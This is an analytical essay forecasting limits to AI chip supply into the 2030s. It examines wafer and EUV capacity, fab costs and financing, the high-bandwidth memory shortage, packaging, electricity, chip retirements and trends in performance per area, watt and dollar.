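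From the 2025 base of about 3.5 million wafers a year, growth of 14% would add 490,000 wafers in the first year. Growth of 65% would add 2.3 million, or about 190,000 a month, which is more than TSMC's entire 3-nanometre capacity in mid-2026. To keep growing at 65%, the industry would have to add another 3.8 million the following year.

The first year's wafers alone would occupy nearly 80 EUV machines at the speed Patel gives. If demand for memory rose in the same proportion as in his gigawatt example, the total would be about 140, more than ASML hopes to make in 2028. Two years later, the industry would need about 390 machines a year and nearly three times as many new clean rooms and trained crews as in the first year.

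The 14% projection may be too low for the late 2020s. It predates much of the expansion that chipmakers announced in 2026, and the EUV fleet could grow about 22% a year. But some of those machines go to memory makers, which accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026. ASML expected its sales to them to rise about 75% over the year. SEMI forecasts that spending on equipment for fabs using standard 300-millimetre wafers will rise about 14% in 2027, from $133 billion to $151 billion. That total includes equipment for older processes, so leading-edge spending may be rising faster.

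Growth of 14 to 22% a year is therefore plausible for leading-edge wafers in the late 2020s. On a logarithmic scale, 65% growth is two and a half times as fast as 22% growth and nearly four times as fast as 14% growth.

### Skilled workers

In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (2025), Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt concluded that the main bottleneck in AI chip manufacturing over the following decade would be a lack of people with the necessary skills and experience. They therefore thought manufacturing capacity alone was unlikely to provide more than 10³⁶ FLOP of cumulative compute by 2034, though they still considered a significant expansion over present production plausible.

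The estimate of 10³⁶ FLOP is a very loose ceiling. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had AI chips equivalent to roughly 15 million H100s at the end of 2025. Running at full rated speed for a year, those chips could perform about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. To reach 10³⁶ FLOP in total by the end of 2034, the world's stock would have to grow more than fivefold every year. Growth of 3x a year, about the rate in 2025, would produce only around 1% of that total. The ceiling is mainly evidence against forecasts in which advanced AI arrives early by using an extremely large amount of compute. It is no help in choosing between growth of, say, 1.3x and 2x a year in the 2030s.

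The point about skilled labour also applies at much lower growth rates. If a fab's workforce grows in step with its output and nobody leaves, 23% of the staff have less than two years' experience when growth is 14% a year. At 65% a year, 63% do, and those newcomers have to run some of the world's most sensitive manufacturing processes.

Higher pay and more training should ease some of the worker shortage. New technicians can start work after two or three months of instruction, and a full qualification takes about two years. Engineers who can trace a defect through hundreds of process steps need much longer, and they learn mostly by working in a fab. More engineers can learn these skills as new fabs open, but moving experienced people from an old fab to start a new one can temporarily reduce the old fab's output.

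### Announced fabs and real ones

TSMC makes over 90% of the world's most advanced chips, so its plans largely determine how much production grows over the next few years. In late 2026 it was building and equipping about 20 fabs at once, up from its usual four or five, according to SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. Thirteen are in Taiwan, and five or six will open abroad over the next few years (周, 2026, *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*). The projects TSMC discussed that October were at very different stages.

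| Project | Stage in October 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| 2-nanometre lines in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung | Producing and expanding | Since late 2025 |
| New 3-nanometre fab in Tainan | Nearing production | First half of 2027 |
| Second Arizona fab | Building complete, tools going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan | TSMC has decided to build it | First half of 2028 |
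| Second Japanese fab | On schedule | 2028 |
| Third Arizona fab | Ahead of its earlier schedule | 2028 at the earliest |
| Texas | TSMC is evaluating sites | No date |

The plans involving the most money are the least certain. TSMC has pledged $265 billion for Arizona, including $100 billion added in July 2026, according to Boston 25 News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US*. The pledge covers many years and several unbuilt fabs. In Texas, TSMC is discussing a role in Terafab, a chip complex that Elon Musk plans, but the two sides disagree about who would run it. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, insists that TSMC must operate any such plant, while Musk wrote that "we will build and run the fab" and that TSMC might sublease part of it.

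Capital spending is a better guide than pledges. TSMC budgeted $60–64 billion for 2026, compared with about $40 billion in 2025 and $30 billion in each of the two years before. It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, so to reach even the lower end of its budget it had to spend about $19 billion in the last quarter, 40% more than in the third. Goldman Sachs expected TSMC to spend $85 billion in 2027, and UBS expected $90 billion.

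TSMC could not equip 20 large fabs quickly on those budgets. At $20 billion each, the fabs would cost $400 billion, more than six years of spending at the 2026 rate and more than four at $90 billion a year. Some of the fabs may be smaller and cheaper, but TSMC must also pay for packaging plants from the same budget. It can build a shell early for a fifth to a third of a fab's cost and delay most tool orders until it is sure of the demand. A count of fabs under construction therefore overstates how much capacity will arrive soon. Having the shells ready could still let TSMC expand faster later, if ASML and other suppliers can deliver the tools.

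### Who would pay

The cost of a new fab doubles about every four years. This pattern is called Rock's law, after the investor and Intel board member Arthur Rock (Conversable Economist, 2025). It amounts to growth of 19% a year, far faster than the world economy. At that rate, if a new fab cost $20 billion in 2024, one would cost $80 billion in 2032 and $160 billion in 2036.

Making a chip's parts smaller improves the chip but raises costs, because smaller parts require more precise tools and a cleaner environment, as Brian Potter explains in an essay on SemiWiki. EUV machines cost about $150 million at first, and Patel expects them to cost $400 million by 2028, though he adds that their capabilities have more than doubled.

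Rock's law overstates the cost of growth if newer fabs also produce more. If output per fab did not rise at all, expanding capacity 14% a year would require spending to grow 36% a year (1.14 × 1.19), doubling every 2.3 years. If output per fab rose as fast as the cost, spending would need to grow only 14% a year. The true figure probably lies between the two. Rising costs also reduce the number of companies that can afford to compete, because smaller fabs are not proportionally cheaper. Even a small modern fab would need a whole EUV machine, which is expensive and would sit idle much of the time.

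TSMC can afford to build considerably more than it is building. It usually spends 30 to 50% of its revenue on capital projects. In the third quarter of 2026, in the middle of a boom, it spent just under 30% ($13.8 billion of $46.7 billion) and made a net profit of nearly $24 billion.

Buyers of AI hardware have far more money still. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, describe a "fab capex overhang". TSMC invested about $150 billion over five years, or $30 billion a year, including the money for its 5- and 3-nanometre processes. Nvidia used about 20% of TSMC's capacity, so roughly $6 billion of fab investment a year supported about $200 billion of Nvidia revenue in 2025. One year of Nvidia's earnings could have covered TSMC's capital spending for the previous three years. Patel and Dean conclude that Nvidia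 could finance an entire new generation of fabs.

The price of fabs is a small obstacle, but chipmakers take a risk that their customers do not. An AI company can cut its orders within a year or two, while a chipmaker needs many years of sales to recover its investment in a fab. Patel and Dean describe how, in the early 2000s, makers of gas turbines expanded for a boom in electricity demand, then nearly went bankrupt when demand collapsed and their factories sat idle. Chipmakers have been through similar cycles. Dylan Patel says that TSMC prefers to give scarce capacity to ordinary processors rather than AI chips when it can, because it considers that business more stable.

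Even a pause in the growth of chip purchases would leave new fabs idle. If AI companies buy the same number of chips each year, the existing fabs can make them all, and chipmakers need new capacity only for newer processes. Fab construction is therefore much more volatile than chip sales. The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) reports that Zavier Wong, an analyst at the brokerage eToro, warned that chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if the largest AI buyers slowed their spending. If AI investment levels off around 2030, chipmakers will have the least reason to build new fabs at the time when those fabs have become the main source of growth.

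Buyers can take over some of this risk. Nvidia secured its share of TSMC's 3-nanometre output partly by signing non-cancellable orders before Google or Amazon did. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that leading chipmakers were receiving more long-term commitments and speeding up their expansion as a result. TSMC's 20 building sites suggest that the fear of idle plants has weakened, at least for fabs that will open before 2030. But commitments of two or three years cover only a small part of a fab's life, so a much larger expansion would need longer contracts, prepayments or government support.

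A tenfold expansion of fabs would also need enough customers for the chips. Greenblatt has argued that this would require AI to produce well over $1 trillion of economic value a year, and he doubted that AI would do so long before it became powerful enough to transform the world anyway. If a fifth of TSMC's capacity produced $200 billion of Nvidia revenue, as in Patel and Dean's figures, ten times the whole capacity would produce $10 trillion worth of AI chips a year at the same prices. Prices would surely fall with so much supply, but at a third of the 2025 price the chips would still cost more than $3 trillion a year. Building the fabs would cost much less, around $1.5 trillion spread over several years if costs per wafer stayed the same.

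An expansion smaller than tenfold could pay for itself much sooner. If TSMC doubled its capacity and used half of the total for AI, it would make AI chips worth about $1 trillion a year at 2025 prices, or about $330 billion if prices fell by two thirds. Patel and Dean think that an AI company could plausibly have revenue of more than $400 billion a year by the end of the decade. That much revenue could support a doubling even if AI had not transformed the economy, but a tenfold expansion would need several times as much.

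## Turning wafers into AI computers

A new fab adds compute only if other plants can turn its wafers into working computers. At the end of 2025, extra processor dies would have sat in storage, because AI companies were already using nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### From one wafer to a data centre

Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, explains that an EUV machine prints an area of 26 by 33 millimetres at a time. The dies of the largest AI chips are close to that size. A little over 60 fit on a wafer, because the rectangular dies leave gaps along its round edge.

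Epoch AI estimates that the yield of leading-edge dies is 50 to 85%, with the largest dies at the lower end because each is more likely to contain a defect. If two thirds of a wafer's 60 dies work, that leaves 40, enough for 20 of Nvidia's two-die Blackwell packages.

Testing the dies and cutting up the wafer take one to four weeks. Packaging, assembly and final tests take about eight more weeks. During this stage, each pair of dies receives eight stacks of HBM. With the more mature packaging method, 95 to 99% of packages work. Blackwell uses a more complex method with a somewhat lower yield. If packaging fails, the plant has to discard both the dies and the memory.

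These steps give a formula for a fab's yearly output:

packages = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per package

Suppose a new fab produces 20,000 wafers a month, about an eighth of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity in mid-2026, and all of them carry Blackwell-sized dies. A Blackwell rack uses 132 kilowatts, according to Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast.

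| Step | Assumption | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 20,000 a month | 240,000 |
| Candidate dies | 60 per wafer | 14.4 million |
| Good dies | Two thirds work | 9.6 million |
| Working packages | Two dies each, 95% work | 4.6 million |
| Racks | 72 packages each | 63,000 |
| Server power | 132 kilowatts per rack | 8.4 gigawatts |

Raising the die yield from 50% to 85% would increase the result by 70% without any extra wafers. Dylan Patel estimates that each gigawatt requires 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, which gives a lower total of 4.4 gigawatts. His figure is for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, and probably includes wafers for the other processors in each rack. Yields may also be lower on a newer process. A fab of this size therefore supplies roughly 4 to 8 gigawatts of AI computers a year. For comparison, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 needed a little over 10 gigawatts,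 according to Epoch AI estimates reported by The Decoder (2026).

### Which shortage comes first

The fab in this example would need a lot of memory and packaging capacity at other plants. At Patel's rate of 170,000 memory wafers per gigawatt, even 4.4 gigawatts a year would require about 62,000 memory wafers a month, three times the fab's own output. Packaging plants also measure their capacity in wafers, each of which holds about 16 Blackwell-sized packages. The fab's dies would fill about 25,000 packaging wafers a month.

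If this fab had opened at the end of 2025 and nothing else had expanded, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would have run out first. Epoch AI estimates that in the last quarter of 2025, the four largest AI chip designers used 97% of the world's HBM and 84% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity. That left almost no memory for the new fab's dies. The remaining packaging capacity could have handled at most two fifths of them, and smaller designers were already using some of it.

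A year earlier, packaging had been the tighter constraint. The same four designers used 98 to 99% of packaging capacity around the start of 2025, but only about two thirds of the HBM during 2024. TSMC then expanded packaging quickly, while Nvidia moved to chips that need much more memory. The tightest constraint can therefore move to a different stage of production within a year, and expanding capacity at one stage may add little compute before another stage becomes the limit.

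### Why memory is hard to expand

An HBM stack typically has 8 to 16 thin memory dies, with thousands of vertical wires running through them. The wires and their control circuits take up space that would hold data in an ordinary memory chip. Stacking also causes losses, because one faulty layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of 12 layers had a 99% chance of working, only 89% of the stacks would work. Patel estimates that together these effects make HBM use about four times as much wafer area per byte as ordinary memory.

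Newer AI chips also need more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, the B200 has 192 and the B300 has 288. Epoch AI estimates that HBM accounted for $31.5 billion of the $52.1 billion spent on AI chip components in 2025, compared with $7 billion for processor dies and $8.3 billion for packaging.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's HBM. SK Hynix had 58% of the market in the first quarter of 2026, according to TweakTown's *SK Hynix plans to double wafer production capacity by 2030* (2026).

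The quickest way to get more HBM is to make less memory for phones and laptops. Patel said in March 2026 that consumer devices still accounted for more than half of memory demand. Memory prices had tripled, which raised the cost of the memory in an iPhone from about $50 to $150. He expected phone sales to fall from 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and to 500–600 million in 2027, mostly because of fewer cheap phones. But shifting memory from consumer devices to AI is a one-time source of growth, like AI's rising share of processor wafers. Even if AI took every wafer that now goes to consumer devices, its memory supply would only a little more than double, and further growth would depend on new memory fabs.

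Memory makers had built few new fabs. They lost money in 2023 and stopped building. After AI increased demand for memory, prices took about a year to rise, and construction started three to six months after that. Patel therefore expected no significant new fabs until late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, makers fitted more equipment into existing buildings, and Micron bought a Taiwanese fab that had made older kinds of chip.

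Estimates of the lead time vary, even from the same person. Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Hynix's parent company, said in June 2026 that a new memory fab takes "at least three years" (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix to double wafer production within five years, chief says*, 2026). Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that he said at the same event that a fab on an undeveloped site takes more than five years. The two figures are compatible if the longer one includes preparing the land and raising output. *HBM Supply Shortage to Continue Through 2027* (The Asia Business Daily) reports that SK Hynix's M15X fab took two years to build before the first equipment arrived in late 2025. It was due to start at 40,000 wafers a month in the second half of 2026 and reach about 80,000 in 2027. The 20,000-wafer fab in the example would need most of that time.

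SK Hynix plans to double its total output to roughly a million wafers a month by 2030 or 2031. Much of the increase comes from a new site at Yongin, which should add 360,000 a month by mid-2030. The South Korean government wants to double the country's memory capacity over the same period. Doubling in five years means growing only 15% a year, close to the 14% that SEMI projected for advanced processor wafers. HBM supply can grow faster than this only while HBM's share of memory wafers is rising.

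Better memory designs could help in the 2030s. Memory makers plan to introduce 3D DRAM, which has many layers of memory cells on a single die, by the end of the decade or early in the next. Patel thinks it will very likely work. It would produce far more bits from each pass through an EUV machine, but makers would have to replace much of the other equipment in their fabs.

### How long will the memory shortage last?

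In less than a year, SK Hynix pushed back its forecast for the end of the memory shortage by about three years. In October 2025, it expected HBM to remain scarce through 2027. By March 2026, SK chairman Chey expected supply across the industry to fall more than 20% short of demand through 2030, according to Digital Watch's *Memory chip shortage could last until 2030, SK chairman warns* (2026). In July, chief executive Kwak Noh-jung said that 2027 would be the worst year in the industry's history and that demand would exceed his company's capacity even beyond 2030, according to Yang and Li's *SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027* (2026). In August, he expected the shortage to last through the end of 2030, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026).

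These forecasts come from a company that benefits when customers fear a shortage and sign long contracts. The bank UBS was more cautious and expected ordinary memory to be undersupplied until at least the second quarter of 2028. The construction schedules are stronger evidence than any of these forecasts. A shortage is very likely through 2027 because few new fabs can open before then, but the outlook for around 2030 is less clear. Yongin should be producing large volumes by then, and memory could become plentiful if AI spending levels off at the same time. Some investors already worry that the Korean expansion will leave memory makers with too much capacity.

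### Advanced packaging can grow faster

The main packaging method for AI chips is TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). It connects the dies and memory stacks through a layer of very fine wiring. This layer sits on a base called the substrate, which connects the package to the rest of the server.

| End of year | TSMC's CoWoS capacity, wafers a month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
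| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 120,000–140,000 |

The first three rows are benchmarks that Epoch AI collected, and the last comes from TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). Capacity grew about 2.2x a year from 2023 to 2025, faster than the 60% a year that *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026* (Shilov, 2024) said TSMC had planned. Other packaging companies were expected to add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. TrendForce reported that demand exceeded supply by about 20% in June 2026 and that investors expected the gap to narrow to 10% by the end of the year.

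Packaging capacity expands faster than chip production because the wiring is much coarser than the circuits on a processor and the process is simpler. A company can also reuse buildings that would not suit a leading-edge fab. TSMC's AP8 packaging plant is a former display factory, and Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) forecast that it would pass 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026. Packaging also costs less. In its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC assigned 70 to 80% of its 2026 capital budget to advanced chip processes and 10 to 20% to packaging, testing, mask-making and other items combined.

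Some packaging plants still take years to build. SK Hynix is spending more than $4 billion on one in Indiana that will package HBM. Its clean room is due to open in the second half of 2028, with volume production a year later. In January 2026, TSMC was still applying for permits for its first packaging plant in Arizona, although its first fab there had been in volume production since late 2024.

Packages are also getting larger, so fewer fit on each wafer. The 16 Blackwell-sized packages in the example cover only about two thirds of a wafer. TSMC is developing packaging on rectangular panels, which waste less space around the edges. It plans pilot production for mid-2027, and TrendForce expects full production in 2028 or 2029. With these options, packaging is unlikely to limit AI compute for long in the 2030s.

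### Chips or electricity?

The last stage is installing the chips in a data centre with enough power. In 2024, Epoch AI expected electricity to limit AI training before chip manufacturing did. The evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that chip manufacturing was the first limit, although power shortages delayed many projects.

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, said that some buyers would have to wait until 2029 for transformers, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026). He added that only about 5 of the 16 gigawatts of announced data centres were under construction. Mario Morales of AMD called electricity the ultimate constraint and predicted that AI would need about 700 gigawatts by 2030. Chen says this is more than twice today's global power capacity. That cannot be right, because the United States alone has about 1,200 gigawatts of power stations. Morales may have meant the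 capacity of data centres.

Chipmakers probably could not supply 700 gigawatts of AI computers by 2030. At Patel's rate of three and a half EUV machines per gigawatt, that would take roughly the entire capacity of the world's EUV machines from 2026 to 2030, leaving none for phones or laptops. Anyone who forecasts that electricity will be the limit at that level has to assume that the industry will make far more chips than it plans to.

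Prices also suggest that chips were scarcer than power in 2026. Wafers and memory both became more expensive, and buyers would have had little reason to pay more if finished chips were piling up for lack of electricity. Mujtaba's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* reports that TSMC's chief executive expected shortages to continue into 2027 and beyond. The evidence is not conclusive, because companies may buy chips early for data centres that will open later. Patel also said construction delays had kept several cloud companies from delivering all the computing capacity they had promised.

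Electricity supply should be easier to expand over several years. Patel and Dean estimate that it takes about two years to build a gigawatt data centre, but more than five to connect a large new power source to the American grid. Developers can avoid that wait by generating power on site. Power generation accounts for only about 7% of a data centre's cost, while chips account for 60 to 70%, so it can be worth paying twice as much for power to get the chips running sooner. Dylan Patel lists aircraft and ship engines, fuel cells, and solar panels with batteries as alternatives to large gas turbines.

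Another option is to use the existing grid better. Power companies build enough capacity for the few hottest days of the year, so much of it is idle the rest of the time. A Duke University study that Patel and Dean cite found that the American grid could support another 76 gigawatts of data centres if the data centres agreed to cut their power use for about 22 hours a year. Patel and Dean estimate that this extra capacity would last only until 2028 if AI grows very fast.

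Chips are therefore more likely than electricity to limit AI compute worldwide in the 2030s. A company that plans a fab several years ahead has the same time to arrange power, and can ship the chips to whichever country has spare electricity. China, for example, generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States but has too few advanced chips. Power could still limit AI compute in some regions. If AI used a quarter of the chip capacity that Patel forecasts for 2030, its servers would need another 50 gigawatts every year, more than a tenth of average American electricity output. Cooling and other losses would add 20 to 30%.

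### Replacing old chips

AI companies can use all the working chips they have bought over the years. The size of this stock changes according to a simple formula:

change in stock = production − retirements

Retirements have hardly mattered so far because production has grown so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the world installed 2.7 times as much AI compute in 2025 as in 2024. If that growth continued and every chip lasted five years, retirements would offset less than 1% of each year's production. The A100 chips that Nvidia sold in early 2022 had about as much computing power as 47,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Retiring all of those A100s would remove only 0.3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

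Chip retirements become important a few years after production slows. In the following example, production doubles every year until it reaches 100 units in 2031, then grows 20% a year. All chips are equally fast and last exactly five years.

| Year | Production | Retirements | Stock at year-end | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 100 | 3 | 194 | 2x |
| 2032 | 120 | 6 | 308 | 1.59x |
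| 2033 | 144 | 13 | 439 | 1.43x |
| 2034 | 173 | 25 | 587 | 1.34x |
| 2035 | 207 | 50 | 744 | 1.27x |
| 2036 | 249 | 100 | 893 | 1.20x |

The stock of chips keeps growing faster than production for the first four years, because each year's output is large compared with what companies already own. By 2036, 40% of new chips only replace old ones. If production had stayed at 100 units a year after 2031, the stock would have stopped growing at 500 in 2035.

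Retiring old chips matters less when new chips are faster. If the total computing power of each year's new chips grows 1.5x a year, through better designs as well as more wafers, the chips retired after five years have only 13% as much computing power as that year's new ones.

The lifetime of an AI chip is uncertain. Patel and Dean assume three years, because newer chips soon make old ones uneconomic, while cloud companies often plan for five. With production growing a steady 20% a year, replacements would take 58% of output if chips lasted three years, 40% if they lasted five and 23% if they lasted eight.

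Chip lifetimes will probably lengthen if new chips remain scarce. Dylan Patel calculates that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour over a five-year life. Some AI companies have agreed to pay up to $2.40 an hour to rent two-year-old chips for another two or three years, because better models have made the chips' output more valuable. A shortage of electricity would shorten lifetimes, because owners would replace old chips sooner to get more computation from the same power supply.

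Replacement chips also need fewer new data centres, because the buildings last 12 to 20 years. In the 2036 row, 100 of the 249 new units could go into existing buildings if they used the same amount of power as the chips they replaced. Builders would then need new sites and power connections for only the other 149.

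## Making each chip do more

When fabs cannot make more wafers, designers can still get more computation from each one. The size of the gain depends on the measure. Nvidia's B200, which started shipping in late 2024, is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100 of 2022, according to Epoch AI's chip data. But the B200 has two dies instead of one, draws 1,200 watts instead of 700 and costs $37,000 instead of $25,000. It is 1.7 times as fast per dollar, 1.5 times as fast per watt and only 1.26 times as fast per die.

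### Speed per chip, area, watt and dollar

Speed per chip has grown about 1.6x a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. This matters to developers who connect thousands of chips, because data moves faster within a chip than between chips. But speed per chip is a poor guide to the world's supply of compute, since a designer can raise it just by putting more silicon in each package.

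Speed per area determines how much compute a fixed number of wafers can provide. A commenter under Vladimir Nesov's post estimated that speed per area grows about 1.35x a year if chips keep using the same number of bits to store each number.

Speed per watt matters most when electricity is scarce. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates that it grows 1.4x a year. The newer overview repeats that figure but also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is 1.29x a year. Recent chips fit the lower figure, since a B200 does about 2.7 times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of about 1.3x a year. Processors account for about 40% of the power that AI data centres use, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If they needed half as much power and nothing else changed, the whole site would use only about 20% less.

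Speed per dollar, or price-performance, matters most when budgets are the limit. Epoch AI measured that it grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The longer trend is slower, with speed per dollar doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or growing about 32% a year.

| Measure | Matters most when | Long-run growth a year | Growth a year from H100 to B200 |
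|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | Connecting many chips is hard | 1.6x | 1.6x |
| Speed per area | Wafers are scarce | 1.35x | 1.1x |
| Speed per watt | Electricity is scarce | 1.3x to 1.4x | 1.2x |
| Speed per dollar | Money is scarce | 1.3x | 1.3x |

The 49% figure is higher partly because it fully counts gains from using shorter numbers. It is based on a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, using the format that gives the highest result. By this measure, Nvidia's B300 offers about 1.3 times as much performance per dollar as the B200, because its 4-bit arithmetic is faster. With 8-bit numbers, the B300 is no faster than the B200 and costs 16% more.

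The B300 made up more than half of chip spending at the end of 2025, so the choice of which speed to use for it affects the trend. Comparing only the first quarter of 2023 with the last quarter of 2025 gives growth of 1.40x a year. Valuing the B300 at its 8-bit speed lowers this to about 1.30x, close to the long-run rate. The 49% annual growth rate also includes the switch to Blackwell, before which growth was only 6% a year. The long-run rate is therefore a better starting point for the 2030s.

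### Checking the estimate for speed per area

The commenter divided the 1.35x into about 1.25x from transistor density (the number of transistors in a given area) and 1.1x from better chip design. Nvidia's published specifications provide a test of these figures. The table gives speeds for 16-bit arithmetic. The dies are all close to the largest size a lithography machine can print, so their speeds can be compared as if the dies had the same area.

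| Chip | Year | Transistors per die | Operations a second per die | Operations a second per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 21 billion | 125 trillion | 5,900 |
| A100 | 2020 | 54 billion | 312 trillion | 5,800 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 billion | 989 trillion | 12,400 |
| B200 | 2024 | 104 billion | 1,250 trillion | 12,000 |

From 2017 to 2024, Nvidia's speed per die rose tenfold, or 1.39x a year. Transistors per die contributed 1.26x a year and speed per transistor 1.11x. These figures are very close to the commenter's estimates.

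But the gains were uneven. Speed per transistor doubled between the A100 and the H100, when Nvidia doubled the throughput of its matrix units and raised the clock speed. It did not improve in either of the other two steps. A forecast of 1.1x a year from design therefore assumes that engineers will find another doubling about every seven years. The growth in transistors also slowed, from 1.37x a year in the first step to 1.22x in the second and 1.14x in the third.

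### Smaller transistors

At 1.25x a year, density doubles every 3.1 years, compared with about every two years under Moore's law as usually stated. The same commenter expected density growth to keep slowing, averaging 1.1x to 1.2x a year through 2045, if no advanced AI arrives first.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a 4-nanometre process, and their successors, the Rubin chips, use a 3-nanometre one. This raises density from about 130 million to 180 million transistors per square millimetre, or 1.4x in about two years. If lower power use also allows a clock speed 1.4 times as high, each Rubin die would be about twice as fast as a Blackwell die.

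The next steps are smaller. TSMC says its 2-nanometre process fits about 15% more transistors into a typical chip than its 3-nanometre process, and that its next full step, A14, due in 2028, will fit about 20% more again. Together these increase transistor density 1.38x in roughly five years, or 1.07x a year, which is below the commenter's range. Energy efficiency improves faster. TSMC expects each step to cut power use by 25 to 30% at the same speed, which works out to 1.12x to 1.15x a year in speed per watt.

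Transistor density could grow faster again in the 2030s. ASML's High-NA machines should be in wider use by then, and the company is considering a still more precise type, Hyper-NA. Chipmakers are also developing ways to stack transistors on top of each other. No one has yet used any of these technologies to make AI chips in volume, so it is uncertain how much they will increase density.

One reason for the slowdown is that on-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking. A processor keeps the data it is about to use in static random-access memory (SRAM), on the same die as the arithmetic circuits. SRAM cells are the same size on TSMC's main 3-nanometre process as on its 5-nanometre process, and only a little smaller on its 2-nanometre process.

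Suppose SRAM takes up 30% of a die, and a new process packs the other circuits 1.6 times as densely but doesn't shrink the SRAM. The same design then needs 74% of the original area (0.30 + 0.70 / 1.6), so overall density rises only 1.36x. As the other circuits shrink, SRAM takes up a growing part of the die, so each new process helps less. Designers can move some of this memory to a separate die made on an older, cheaper process, but those dies need wafers and packaging too.

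### Matrix units and shorter numbers

Training and running a model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor core handles a few numbers per instruction and spends much of its energy fetching instructions and moving data. A matrix unit, which Nvidia calls a tensor core, multiplies whole blocks of numbers with one instruction, so more of the chip's area and power go to arithmetic.

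Nvidia introduced matrix units with the V100. Its predecessor, the P100, had 15 billion transistors and performed about 21 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The V100 had 21 billion transistors and performed 125 trillion operations a second, so it was about six times as fast with 1.4 times as many transistors. Designers can still enlarge and improve the matrix units, as Nvidia did for the H100, but they can't repeat the gain from introducing them.

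Shorter numbers have given a similar boost. A circuit that multiplies shorter numbers is smaller, and the chip has less data to move. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed. AI developers used to work with 32-bit numbers and now use 8 or 4 bits. Going from 32 bits to 4 halves the length three times, which makes chips about eight times as fast. Over ten years, that is growth of 1.23x a year.

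Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below 4 bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, a 2-bit number four and a 1-bit number two. Chips partly make up for this by giving each small block of numbers a shared scale. Even if models worked equally well with 1-bit numbers, speed could only double twice more. A developer that still trains with 8-bit numbers could gain one more doubling by moving to 4-bit. At growth of 1.2x a year, a doubling equals just under four years of progress.

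Matrix units and shorter numbers account for a large part of past progress. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that speed per chip grew 1.36x a year with 16-bit numbers, before counting gains from these two sources. An introduction to the same Epoch AI hardware database put the growth in raw operations at about 1.2x a year. Since total growth was 1.6x a year, matrix units and shorter numbers account for between a third and three fifths of the improvement, though this split is approximate because the periods differ somewhat. A forecast that extends the 1.6x trend into the 2030s therefore includes gains that developers have mostly used up.

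### Packaging, memory and networks

Joining two dies in one package, as Nvidia did with Blackwell, doubles speed per chip but doesn't increase speed per unit of silicon area. The main benefit of better packaging is that the dies spend less time idle, because they can exchange data faster within a package and the package has room for more high-bandwidth memory. Better packaging can also lower the cost of the equipment around the chips, because a data centre needs fewer boards and cables for the same computation. Nesov suggested that such savings might keep price-performance improving even as gains in transistor density slow.

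These gains can be large when a company runs models for users, because the chips then often wait for data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while computing speed grew 2.6x. The finding comes from an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

Manufacturers claim even larger gains. NVIDIA says in *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* that Blackwell produces up to 50 times as much output per megawatt as Hopper, the H100's generation, on one model. Rated speed per watt rose only about 1.5x. The rest of the gain comes from 4-bit numbers, faster memory, better networks and a test that favours the new system, so a 50x gain is unlikely on other work.

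The gain from better data movement is also limited, because a chip cannot run faster than its rated speed. Training runs reach perhaps 40% of that speed, so removing all waiting would make them 2.5 times as fast, a gain that cannot be repeated. Running models usually leaves more of the chip idle, so the possible gain is larger. Once chips reach their rated speed, further progress again requires faster chips.

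### How close are the physical limits?

Epoch AI's 2022 forecast *Predicting GPU Performance* estimated when graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, would stop getting faster. The researchers studied 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Transistor size and the number of cores, the units that calculate in parallel, explained almost all of the growth in speed.

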